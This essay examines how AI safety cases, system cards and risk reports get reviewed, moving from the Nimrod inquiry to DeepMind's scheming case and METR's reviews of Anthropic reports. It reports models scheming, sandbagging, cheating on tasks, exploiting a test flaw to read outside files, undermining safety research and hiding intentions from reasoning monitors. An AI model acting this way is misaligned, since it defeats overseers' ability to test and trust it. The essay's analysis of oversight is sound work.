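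Other errors were harder to see from an office. The Military Aviation Authority, which the ministry set up after the review, lists several in the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. According to the safety case, the bay had equipment to detect and put out fires, but it had none. The safety case described the hot-air pipe as in use only while the engines started, but crews routinely used it throughout a flight. It also put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft were having one a fortnight.

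An argument review might well have passed these claims, because each, if true, would have been a decent reason to think a fire unlikely. A mechanic at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, could probably have rejected them in minutes. But the crews and engineers at Kinloss took no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The full version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

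Everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown for 30 years. That record was real evidence, but it was weaker than it looked because the aircraft were ageing and the air force was using them more heavily than before, in Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

The ministry's team was also busy with other things. Its parent organisation had to cut costs by 20 percent in five years, and the team's leader told the inquiry that he felt "abandoned" when a layer of senior supervision above him disappeared. In 1998 an internal review of the fleet had warned that too few people were trying to do too much. Officials dismissed this warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment", according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the Nimrod review's chapter on the ministry's reorganisation. Haddon-Cave thought the pressure partly explained the team's failures but did not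 excuse them.

### Shorter "risk cases"

Haddon-Cave criticized military safety cases in general, not only the one for this aircraft. He thought they were too long and repetitive, partly because consultants padded them to justify their invoices. The writers gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process rather than the substance.

He recommended that each type of aircraft have a single "risk case", backed by one register of risks, which staff would keep up to date for as long as the aircraft flew. The armed forces and their regulator would write it themselves, with a major role for the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. It should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". He wanted the name "risk case" because "safety case" suggests that the answer is already known. Two academics at the University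 of York, whose concerns he shared, similarly said that the writers should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe, and should mark where it still needs work.

Several of these complaints had come up years earlier at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

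In a December 2009 statement about the *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave said the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. But the Military Aviation Authority later found that too many safety cases were still just stores of evidence, with nothing linking the evidence to the claim. The new name did not last, and the authority's manual uses the old one. In 2025, a government review of nuclear regulation still recommended writing safety cases for the people who run the plant and not as "a paper exercise for regulatory approval", Nuclear Engineering International reported.

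AI developers mostly write their own safety documents, so they already follow the advice to keep the work in-house. Judging by Anthropic's 186-page August report, these documents are far from "succinct". But shortening them can remove information a reviewer needs. Lord Cullen sensibly said that a safety case need not contain all the detail if it states which methods the company used and where to find the rest.

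### Confirmation bias and the evidence for safety cases

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is more doubtful about the method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret ambiguous evidence as support. She proposes that they try to show that it is unsafe instead. In testimony that the MIT Energy Initiative published as *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she gave the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend a lot of time writing elaborate arguments but little time making anything safer.

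The bias can spread to the reviewer. In a 2014 discussion on the System Safety Mailing List, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern that a regulator who works through a developer's argument may start to think like the developer. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, asked why, in that case, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the US regulator's behalf were not badly affected. The question is fair, but it doesn't show that those engineers are free of the bias.

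Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety assurance, reject some of the criticism because it assumes that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. They accept confirmation bias as a credible objection.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, a consultant, called this a "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. The comparison is weak evidence because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous with or without a safety case.

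The evidence on the other side is not much better. Habli and colleagues say nobody has established whether most safety activities work, let alone whether they are worth the cost. Buhl and colleagues cite research in which practitioners mostly considered safety cases effective, but many practitioners write safety cases for a living.

Because accidents are rare, it is very hard to tell whether safety cases prevent them. Suppose that safety cases cut a system's yearly chance of a fatal accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Among 100 systems watched for ten years, we would expect one accident without safety cases and half an accident with them. That difference is too small to detect, even though the risk has halved. The Nimrod accident doesn't settle the question either. The people who should have checked the aircraft's safety case hardly read it, so the accident is better evidence about unread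 safety cases than about safety cases in general.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if its goals were bad. It did not try to show that the model's goals were good, which would have been much harder.

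The argument has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of what it is and how people are using and monitoring it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both branches are true, the conclusion follows. The second branch is easier to defend because it requires only that the model lack one of the two abilities. But the first branch has to hold without exception. If a model could do severe harm with only moderate stealth, a test showing that it lacks a top human's stealth would not be enough to support the conclusion.

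DeepMind supported the first branch with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests on tasks meant to stand in for the real abilities.

This layout helps a reviewer a good deal. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise an AI safety-case framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on test evidence. A reviewer can check whether the developer ran the tests properly, but has no written argument linking the results to the claim. Barrett and his colleagues, who reviewed DeepMind's safety case, thought its structure unusually explicit and praised DeepMind for releasing the tests and listing some defeaters itself.

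### How six people reviewed it

The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. Between them they knew system safety, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models, although some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, unlike METR's reviewers at Anthropic. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end.

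The reviewers first studied safety-case methods. Each then read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts, so that nobody would simply adopt a colleague's opinion. Next they worked out what the safety case covered and built their own description of the system. They brainstormed ways a model inside Google could cause severe harm and developed four of them in detail.

Two reviewers each searched one branch for defeaters, then criticised each other's work. Others read the research DeepMind had cited. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. Following Leveson, they set out to show that the system was unsafe.

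According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, many of the problems were obvious from the reviewers' first individual readings, at least once the team had combined everyone's notes. The more experienced reviewers spotted more of them. The team then spent six weeks on structured work, mainly developing these doubts and finding evidence for them. It ran out of time to do this for a few early doubts, including the concern that DeepMind treated the ability to scheme as all-or-nothing, when a model might be partly capable of it.

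### What they found

Several of the problems were omissions. For example, DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms count. So the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which was a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

DeepMind had also provided no model of the system. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind's claim covered only the language model or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. They also did not know who would use the system. "Internal deployment" might mean DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Gmail and Search. A safety argument that is convincing when the users are a few hundred researchers might not be convincing when they include staff who can change software on billions of phones.

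The main claim was also much broader than the text around it. DeepMind claimed in its diagram that the model "could not" cause any severe harm, but the text was mostly about harm through scheming, and the abstract's wording was more cautious ("almost certainly incapable").

The reviewers then challenged the first branch with two real accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the ordinary checks without anyone having to hide it. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had not shown that top human-level stealth was necessary.

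These examples weaken the first branch but do not refute it. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both examples were also accidents, whereas a model doing damage deliberately would have to make a harmful change look innocent. That takes some stealth, though probably less than the best humans have.

For the second branch, the reviewers asked how much the test results should change anyone's mind. They used a standard comparison, in which C is the claim, E the evidence and P a probability:

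P(E if C is true) ÷ P(E if C is false)

Suppose a model without the stealth to cause severe harm would fail DeepMind's tests 95 percent of the time, and a model with it would fail 5 percent of the time. Failure is then 19 times as likely for the incapable model, so someone who started at 50-50 should be 95 percent sure that a model that fails is incapable. But a capable model might fail more often, either because the tests are too narrow or because it fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it would fail 30 percent of the time, the ratio drops to about 3 and the confidence to 76 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The reviewers published no figures of their own because they thought any would be too subjective.

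The reviewers gave a verdict in words instead. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these particular tests of stealth and situational awareness, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. They also noted that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.

The safety case had no clear expiry date either. DeepMind expected it to hold for the near future, but the company was also working to make its models better at planning and understanding their situation, because customers want those things. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state which observed behaviour would invalidate the argument.

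One of their counter-cases was that tests of a finished model can never be enough by themselves, and that a developer must also show it has sound processes and a sound organisation. Feakins and colleagues make the same criticism of AI safety cases generally. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, with tests before release being only one step. The criticism is persuasive, but meeting it would give overseers more to read. A safety case that runs from the first training decisions to retirement could easily grow into the kind of document that Haddon-Cave complained about.

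### Whether it needed four person-months

The reviewers found some of the most serious gaps very early. They remark that if they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the safety case and asked for the missing material, such as a full analysis of how harm could occur, before spending more time on it. In the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases*, a 208-page guide for assessors, the first phase is to confirm that a safety case is suitable for assessment. The FDA does much the same when it refuses to file an incomplete application.

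Without that option, the six reviewers did some of the developer's work themselves, writing their own definition of severe harm, description of the system and analysis of the risks. They found some of this useful because it helped them understand the subject and kept them from simply accepting DeepMind's view. Still, a complete safety case might have taken them less than four person-months to review.

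Other factors suggest that a real review would be harder. The four months covered one round of comments, and a real review would probably need several, with the developer answering and the reviewers checking the answers. The reviewers also examined only the arguments and did not rerun DeepMind's tests. Speed would also matter more in a real review; this one came out almost a year after the safety case.

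The reviewers could not tell whether the document had influenced DeepMind's decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was exploratory research. DeepMind cited it in that model's card, but the company's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers applied the standards they would expect for a deployment decision. If the document was only research, some of their complaints are too harsh, such as the one about missing engineering documents, but the weakness in the first branch would matter either way.

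Six outsiders could do this work only because DeepMind had published its safety case. Even the Nimrod's own crews had no practical way to read the one for their aircraft. A developer can limit criticism by publishing less, and the reviewers worried that their critique might discourage companies from releasing future safety cases. They thanked DeepMind for publishing this one and said they had tried to keep their criticism constructive.

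## System cards and their public readers

Barrett and his colleagues set aside three months for DeepMind's safety case. Usually nobody outside the company has the job of reviewing a system card that closely. The cards' careful readers are mostly bloggers, academics and small research centres, who get each card when the public does, on or near the day of the model's release.

### From one page to 319

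*Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, by Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, lists the lengths of OpenAI's cards, from one page for GPT-3 in 2020 to 60 pages for GPT-5 in August 2025.

Anthropic's system cards are longer. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has 244 pages, according to *Overview*, one reader's guide to it. The June card has 319 pages, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). It covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model sold in two versions. Fable is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, has 212 pages.

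| Card | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 60 |
| OpenAI o1 | 2024 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | about 120 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 60 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2025 | 5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 244 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 212 |

Much of a long card has little to do with catastrophe. In the September card, 31 pages cover the risks in Anthropic's scaling policy, 14 cover hacking and 49 cover whether the model behaves as its makers intended. Another 40 report how well it does at coding, science and office work, and 27 discuss the model's own welfare. The last two pages list websites that Anthropic blocked during one test. An overseer who cared only about severe harm could skip at least a third of the document.

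### One quarter's reading

Anthropic issued five system cards between September and November 2026, starting with the one for Fable 5.1. It then released Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September and Haiku 5.5 in October, each with its own card (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5.2 followed on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Starting with the card for Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, the company published nine cards in under six months, or about one every three weeks.

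In late November, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent cards and addenda. Most have no date, but the last on the list is an October 2026 update, so if the newest come first, all eight appeared in October or November.

Suppose Anthropic's five cards average 200 pages and OpenAI's eight documents average 30. At three minutes a page:

(5 × 200 + 8 × 30) pages × 3 minutes = 62 hours

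That is less than five hours a week, and a faster reader might need much less. The September card has about 392,000 characters, or roughly 65,000 words. At the 250 words a minute that McDonald and Cranor assumed for privacy notices, the whole quarter's reading would take about 25 hours, but few people could take in tables of test results at that speed. The count also leaves out Google, every smaller developer and the original GPT-6 cards, which a reader needs to understand the addenda.

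Still, one person could read both companies' cards as a part-time job, so length alone does not explain why they get so little scrutiny. Checking the arguments is much more work. If each card took 600 hours, roughly what Barrett and colleagues spent, Anthropic's five cards would take 3,000 hours, or about six people working on them 40 hours a week for the whole quarter.

### Reading for what has changed

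Zvi Mowshowitz, the commentator who criticised Anthropic's share-offering document, has reviewed many of these cards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) commented on the November card two days after the model came out. He works this quickly partly by concentrating on what is new, and he gave the training chapter one sentence because it had not meaningfully changed. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he admitted skipping parts of the 319-page card. By September, in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, he explained that the cards now came so often that he would focus on what had changed.

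Reading only what has changed since the previous system card is a sensible way to save time. In company filings, too, a change in wording often meant that something had happened. But a reader who misses a weak argument the first time may never look at it again.

Mowshowitz's most useful objection to the November card concerns a test of whether the model could help develop new biological weapons. Anthropic had teams write research reports with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have. Unless the company sets that number in advance, it can report rising scores in one card after another and never have to act on them.

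He disagreed with Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a separate threshold for autonomy. His argument relied on METR's estimate, published a few days earlier, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9. METR needed the company's internal data to make that estimate, so one of the strongest public objections to the card depended on a reviewer's private access.

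Other readers start out hostile. *Anthropic Fable*, a flyingpenguin blog post based on a reading of all 319 pages of the June card, calls them bloated but concedes that this card is more internally consistent than the April one, which had been easy to fault. Anthropic may have learned from its critics, or its staff may have had more time.

### Bad news under a good headline

Researchers at the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, reviewed the June card more slowly, comparing it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They wanted to know how well the documents reported the evidence, so they did not test the models.

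Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes several ways Mythos 5 was less safe than its predecessors. In tests by the UK government's AI security institute, the model was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, that is, to work against attempts to test its own behaviour. The model and its safeguards were also worse at blocking prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. The model also handled the risk of self-harm less well.

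Anthropic had reported all of this in the card, but the researchers objected that it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. They considered this the clearest case of the company presenting the model as better than the evidence showed. Because the sevenfold figure is a ratio, readers would need the underlying rates to judge how alarming it is, but it still belongs near the front of the card.

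CAISS found regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 comparable to those in Anthropic's. It also credited Anthropic with saying more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which happens when test questions get into the training data. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

The summary at the front of a system card matters a great deal because many people will read nothing else. In June, the summary of a 319-page card was wrong for 16 days in one of the document's most important lines. Anthropic first gave the model's alignment risk as "low", then corrected it to "very low" on June 25. The error made the model look riskier than Anthropic thought it was, so it doesn't suggest the company was hiding anything.

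Anthropic disclosed more in the summary of the September card. It said that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, was slightly worse than Opus 5 for misaligned behaviour overall, and had exploited a flaw in a test environment to read files outside it. These admissions partly address CAISS's complaint, although they are spread over four dense pages.

### The hidden safeguard

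The June card also disclosed that Anthropic had made the model less effective at helping people build advanced language models, for example at designing the systems that train them. Users would not be told when this happened. The disclosure got Anthropic into trouble almost immediately. Jonathon Ready drew attention to the passage, and Willison quoted it on June 10, the day after the card came out.

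Researchers who use Claude were furious because they could no longer tell whether a bad answer reflected the model's full ability. Anthropic told WIRED that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, as Willison reported soon afterwards.

This is the best argument for long cards. In a five-page card, Anthropic would very likely have left the passage out, and users might have kept getting deliberately worse answers without knowing why. The length did not hide the passage for long, because thousands of people had a reason to look through the card and anyone who found the passage could see what was wrong.

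Length makes problems in a system card harder to spot, especially those that a reader can find only by making comparisons. Readers had to go back to older cards to notice that Anthropic had dropped some details about contamination. A weak result is also easy to miss when a page of good ones surrounds it.

Shorter documents create a different problem, because somebody has to choose what goes in. Anthropic publishes summaries of its system cards, each a few pages long, on its Transparency Hub. They include some unfavorable results, such as the finding that Sonnet 5.5 stuck to what it believed under pressure less often than Sonnet 5 did. But Anthropic chooses different topics for different models. The Sonnet 5.5 summary covers political even-handedness and honesty, while the Haiku 5.5 summary covers elections and the model's safety when it acts as an agent, so someone who reads only the summaries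 cannot tell which model is more honest.

### Scoring the companies

Some groups score the documents they read, which makes companies easier to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scores 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These frameworks are policies that describe how a developer will manage catastrophic risks.

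Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored only 54 percent. The scores partly reflect the standard chosen, since AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that aviation built up over decades. But some of the problems do not depend on that standard. Companies often promised only that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, and some had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

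Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact judgement. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective, that they checked whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that a company may not keep its commitments. A framework is also a set of promises, so readers can't infer anything about a particular model from a framework's good score.

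The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader and less detailed, with 33 indicators in six areas. Stanford's transparency index gives credit for disclosure. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, one point depends on whether the company explains how users learn that their data may be used for training. A developer could collect many such points by being open about a dangerous model. Scores like these work well for spotting omissions but poorly for checking whether what a company disclosed is true.

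### Seventy-four claims about GPT-5

Khuu and colleagues, at McMaster University in Canada and Université Côte d'Azur in France, examined a single card, GPT-5's, in more depth. They noticed that OpenAI made many claims about the model's safety without first stating what it had to achieve, so they tried to infer those requirements from the claims.

The researchers defined a claim as any statement that the model had or lacked an ability, or that OpenAI had reduced some threat. Two of them, one experienced in AI safety and one in machine learning, marked the claims in the system card. They then compared their results with a third colleague, an expert in safety-critical systems, in about ten hours of meetings over three weeks. This gave them 74 claims.

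Next, the researchers asked what requirement each claim seemed meant to satisfy, merged overlapping requirements and settled the meaning of vague words. OpenAI had defined "deception" in the card, but the researchers had to define "safeguard" themselves. They ended up with 22 requirements.

The evidence was spread very unevenly across the requirements. Of the 74 claims, 29 related to the requirement that GPT-5 have little or no ability to help with chemical or biological weapons. Only one, the result of a standard test for bias, related to the requirement that GPT-5 be fair. OpenAI had not defined fairness or said which groups it had in mind.

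Another requirement concerned users who become emotionally dependent on the model. OpenAI described research it planned to do on this but gave no results. The GPT-5 card came out in August 2025, and later that month a lawsuit accused the company of negligence after a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT took his own life. The case concerned an earlier model, so the gap in the GPT-5 card cannot have contributed to his death, but it shows why a reader might have wanted more than a plan. OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had not always behaved as intended "in sensitive situations".

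For the requirement on weapons, the researchers drew a diagram with the conclusion at the top, OpenAI's methods for supporting it in the middle and the evidence for each method at the bottom. OpenAI discusses chemical and biological weapons together in the card, but the diagram separates them and shows that the chemical side has much less support. It relies on a single assessment against a threshold and on OpenAI's safeguards around the model. The biological side has three further lines of support. Half of the evidence for the requirement concerns the safeguards, so both sides would lose much of their support if the safeguards failed.

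Someone reading straight through would probably miss this, because the combined section contains a lot of evidence and looks thorough. Nine of the 22 requirements on the researchers' list compare GPT-5 with earlier models, and most of those nine set no fixed standard, though the researchers do not dwell on this. OpenAI could satisfy the deception requirement with a model that still deceived people often, as long as its predecessor did so more often.

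The method counts the claims behind each requirement, which is a crude measure because one excellent experiment can be worth more than 20 mediocre ones. The researchers also reconstructed the requirements themselves, and at least one looks wrong. It requires GPT-5 to "maximize its self-improvement capabilities" within a defined scope, but OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a danger and wanted to show that the model was below its threshold. Three experts spent weeks on the card and still seem to have misread its purpose on this point, so OpenAI should probably have written its requirements down.

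The work took little time by the standards of argument review. Ten hours of meetings with all three people present comes to 30 person-hours, plus the time they spent reading and marking the card on their own. If meeting time grows in proportion to page count, the meetings alone would take about 105 person-hours for Anthropic's September card and 160 for the June one. A university group could easily manage that for one card a year, but not for every release.

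### What outsiders cannot get

Khuu and colleagues write that someone would have to interview a card's writers to learn whether they agree with the requirements. SEC staff with a similar doubt would send a comment letter, and the company would have to answer it. An outside reader can publish a question and hope that enough people repeat it. That worked for the hidden safeguard, which affected paying customers. It is less likely to work for a question about how OpenAI tested for chemical weapons, because few customers would notice the difference.

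Public readers also lack access to the data. Simula reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results in the June card, because Anthropic used internal testing systems, settings it does not offer to customers or more computing power than most groups can afford. Khuu and colleagues had the same difficulty with OpenAI, which kept much of the sensitive test material confidential and did not name the "12 independent PhD experts" who contributed to one test. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a set of questions about making weapons would help people who want to make them. Mowshowitz also found several claims in Anthropic's August risk report hard to judge from outside.

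Public readers cannot delay a release. Even a review that appears within two days comes after customers have started using the model. The US government did stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time after their release. Simula reports that an emergency export-control order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using the models, and that the company shut both down for everyone to comply.

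## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Public readers of a system card cannot see most of the data behind it, but METR has had some of the access they lack. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of four Anthropic reports on catastrophic risk, under terms that changed from one review to the next.

The first report, a pilot, covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. The second report covered sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR reviewed only parts of the other two, the broader risk reports of February and August 2026.

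| Report | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the review | Time to review | METR's main disagreement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Unredacted report, internal review, test samples, written answers, one formal staff interview | Checked for confidential material, changed nothing | 69 days from first draft | The model might hide bad intentions without writing any reasoning about it | Anthropic revised the report; METR's issues fell from 23 to 12 |
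| Opus 4.6 sabotage report (February and March 2026) | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto and redaction; METR reworded one issue | 29 days from first draft | The alignment tests may miss bad behaviour | Anthropic revised the report; METR removed nine entries from its list |
| February 2026 risk report, one section | The report and some non-public material | Terms not in METR's summary | About three months | The evidence does not support the conclusion | METR expected Anthropic to correct the text |
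| August 2026 risk report, two sections | October: internal report only. November: internal data and interviews too | October: veto and redaction, neither used. November: redaction, used heavily | 67 and 83 days from publication | Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold (November) | Anthropic said on November 10 that it had met the threshold |

### How METR grades a claim

In the pilot, Anthropic described nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

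METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades each claim on three criteria. "Adequacy of information" covers whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps that it could easily have filled. "Analytical rigour" covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic is overconfident. The third criterion is whether METR agrees with the claim, and here METR can also use evidence from elsewhere.

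METR sorts its objections by how much they matter to the report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change it. A significant issue casts doubt on part of the argument but does not change the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably overturn it. METR raised no critical issues in either sabotage review.

METR grades its agreement with a claim separately from the reasoning behind it, so it can accept a conclusion while criticising the argument for it. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Opus 4.6, grades 15 claims. METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind seven of them, yet agreed or mostly agreed with 14. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

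That claim matters because a clean test result means little if the model can fake it. METR expected that models could recognise Anthropic's artificial scenarios as tests, and wanted the company to measure how often they did and whether it changed their behaviour. On its own tasks, METR had also seen Opus 4.6 cheat in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

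METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The company relied mostly on a staff survey in which none of 16 people thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR noticed a discrepancy that anyone could have found by comparing two public documents. According to the system card, five of the 16 had at first answered that this was likely or already possible, and all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

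METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before release would not have had that evidence.

### What private questions changed

For the pilot, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. One was that Opus 4's written reasoning was not misleading. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and overseers check this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them.

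Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later discussed the problem publicly in the system card for Haiku 4.5. METR did not suggest that the first answer was dishonest, and Anthropic seems not to have known the right answer until METR pressed it.

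METR also wanted to compare the checklist answers with what employees believed, so it asked to interview staff who had not seen those answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. This is a limited check, but it is more than the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could do.

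Anthropic's private answers about Opus 4.6 mostly made METR less worried. Anthropic had run an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those. This and some further details about the results led METR to downgrade a significant issue to a minor one.

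METR dropped two other issues entirely. In one case, it had asked why Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research. Anthropic's explanation of the cause satisfied METR, but the public review records only that an explanation exists, so readers can't assess it themselves.

Anthropic's most revealing answer concerned SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better at this than earlier models. In correspondence, it told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. The error had made the model look more dangerous, so Anthropic had no obvious reason to conceal it. METR became slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report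 had undetected faults.

Anthropic received METR's draft review on February 25 and sent back a revised report on March 3. METR then removed from its review two significant issues, six minor ones and one that private correspondence had already settled. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had mainly considered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as a source of dangerous goals. METR thought such goals could plausibly come from earlier stages of training too.

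Showing the company a draft improves the report, but it also lets the company fix weak arguments before the public sees them. To address this, METR published both versions of its review on March 12, with a list of what it had removed.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review. METR judged Anthropic's redactions of five passages reasonable, although it thought some of the information in one passage could have been public. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published information it had shared only in correspondence, such as the flaw in the SHADE-Arena experiments.

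### A conclusion without enough evidence

METR was harsher about the February 2026 risk report. Its May review covered the section on automated R&D, where Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model taking over research in any field. METR found the section's evidence inadequate to establish this.

Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions of this kind. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", and a single miscounted answer can matter in such a small survey.

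METR also objected more broadly that Anthropic had concentrated on AI taking over research completely, when AI might speed up AI research a great deal before that happened. By the autumn this had become the central disagreement between them.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field. The Opus 4.6 sabotage review also used later evidence, but here that evidence determined whether METR accepted the conclusion.

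METR also wrote a second version that allowed for the corrections it expected from Anthropic, but recommended that readers use the original. In the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Correcting the survey count was easy, but METR had also asked for better surveys and other kinds of evidence, which take longer to produce.

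### A light review and a deep one

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August 2026 report covered models as of July 15, including one known only as Model 2. This model was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not plan to release it. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model on their own, so what they know about Model 2 comes from Anthropic or from anyone Anthropic gives access.

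Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of the report for the October review of the section on misalignment. Judging by the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section is more than 65 pages long and makes eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence.

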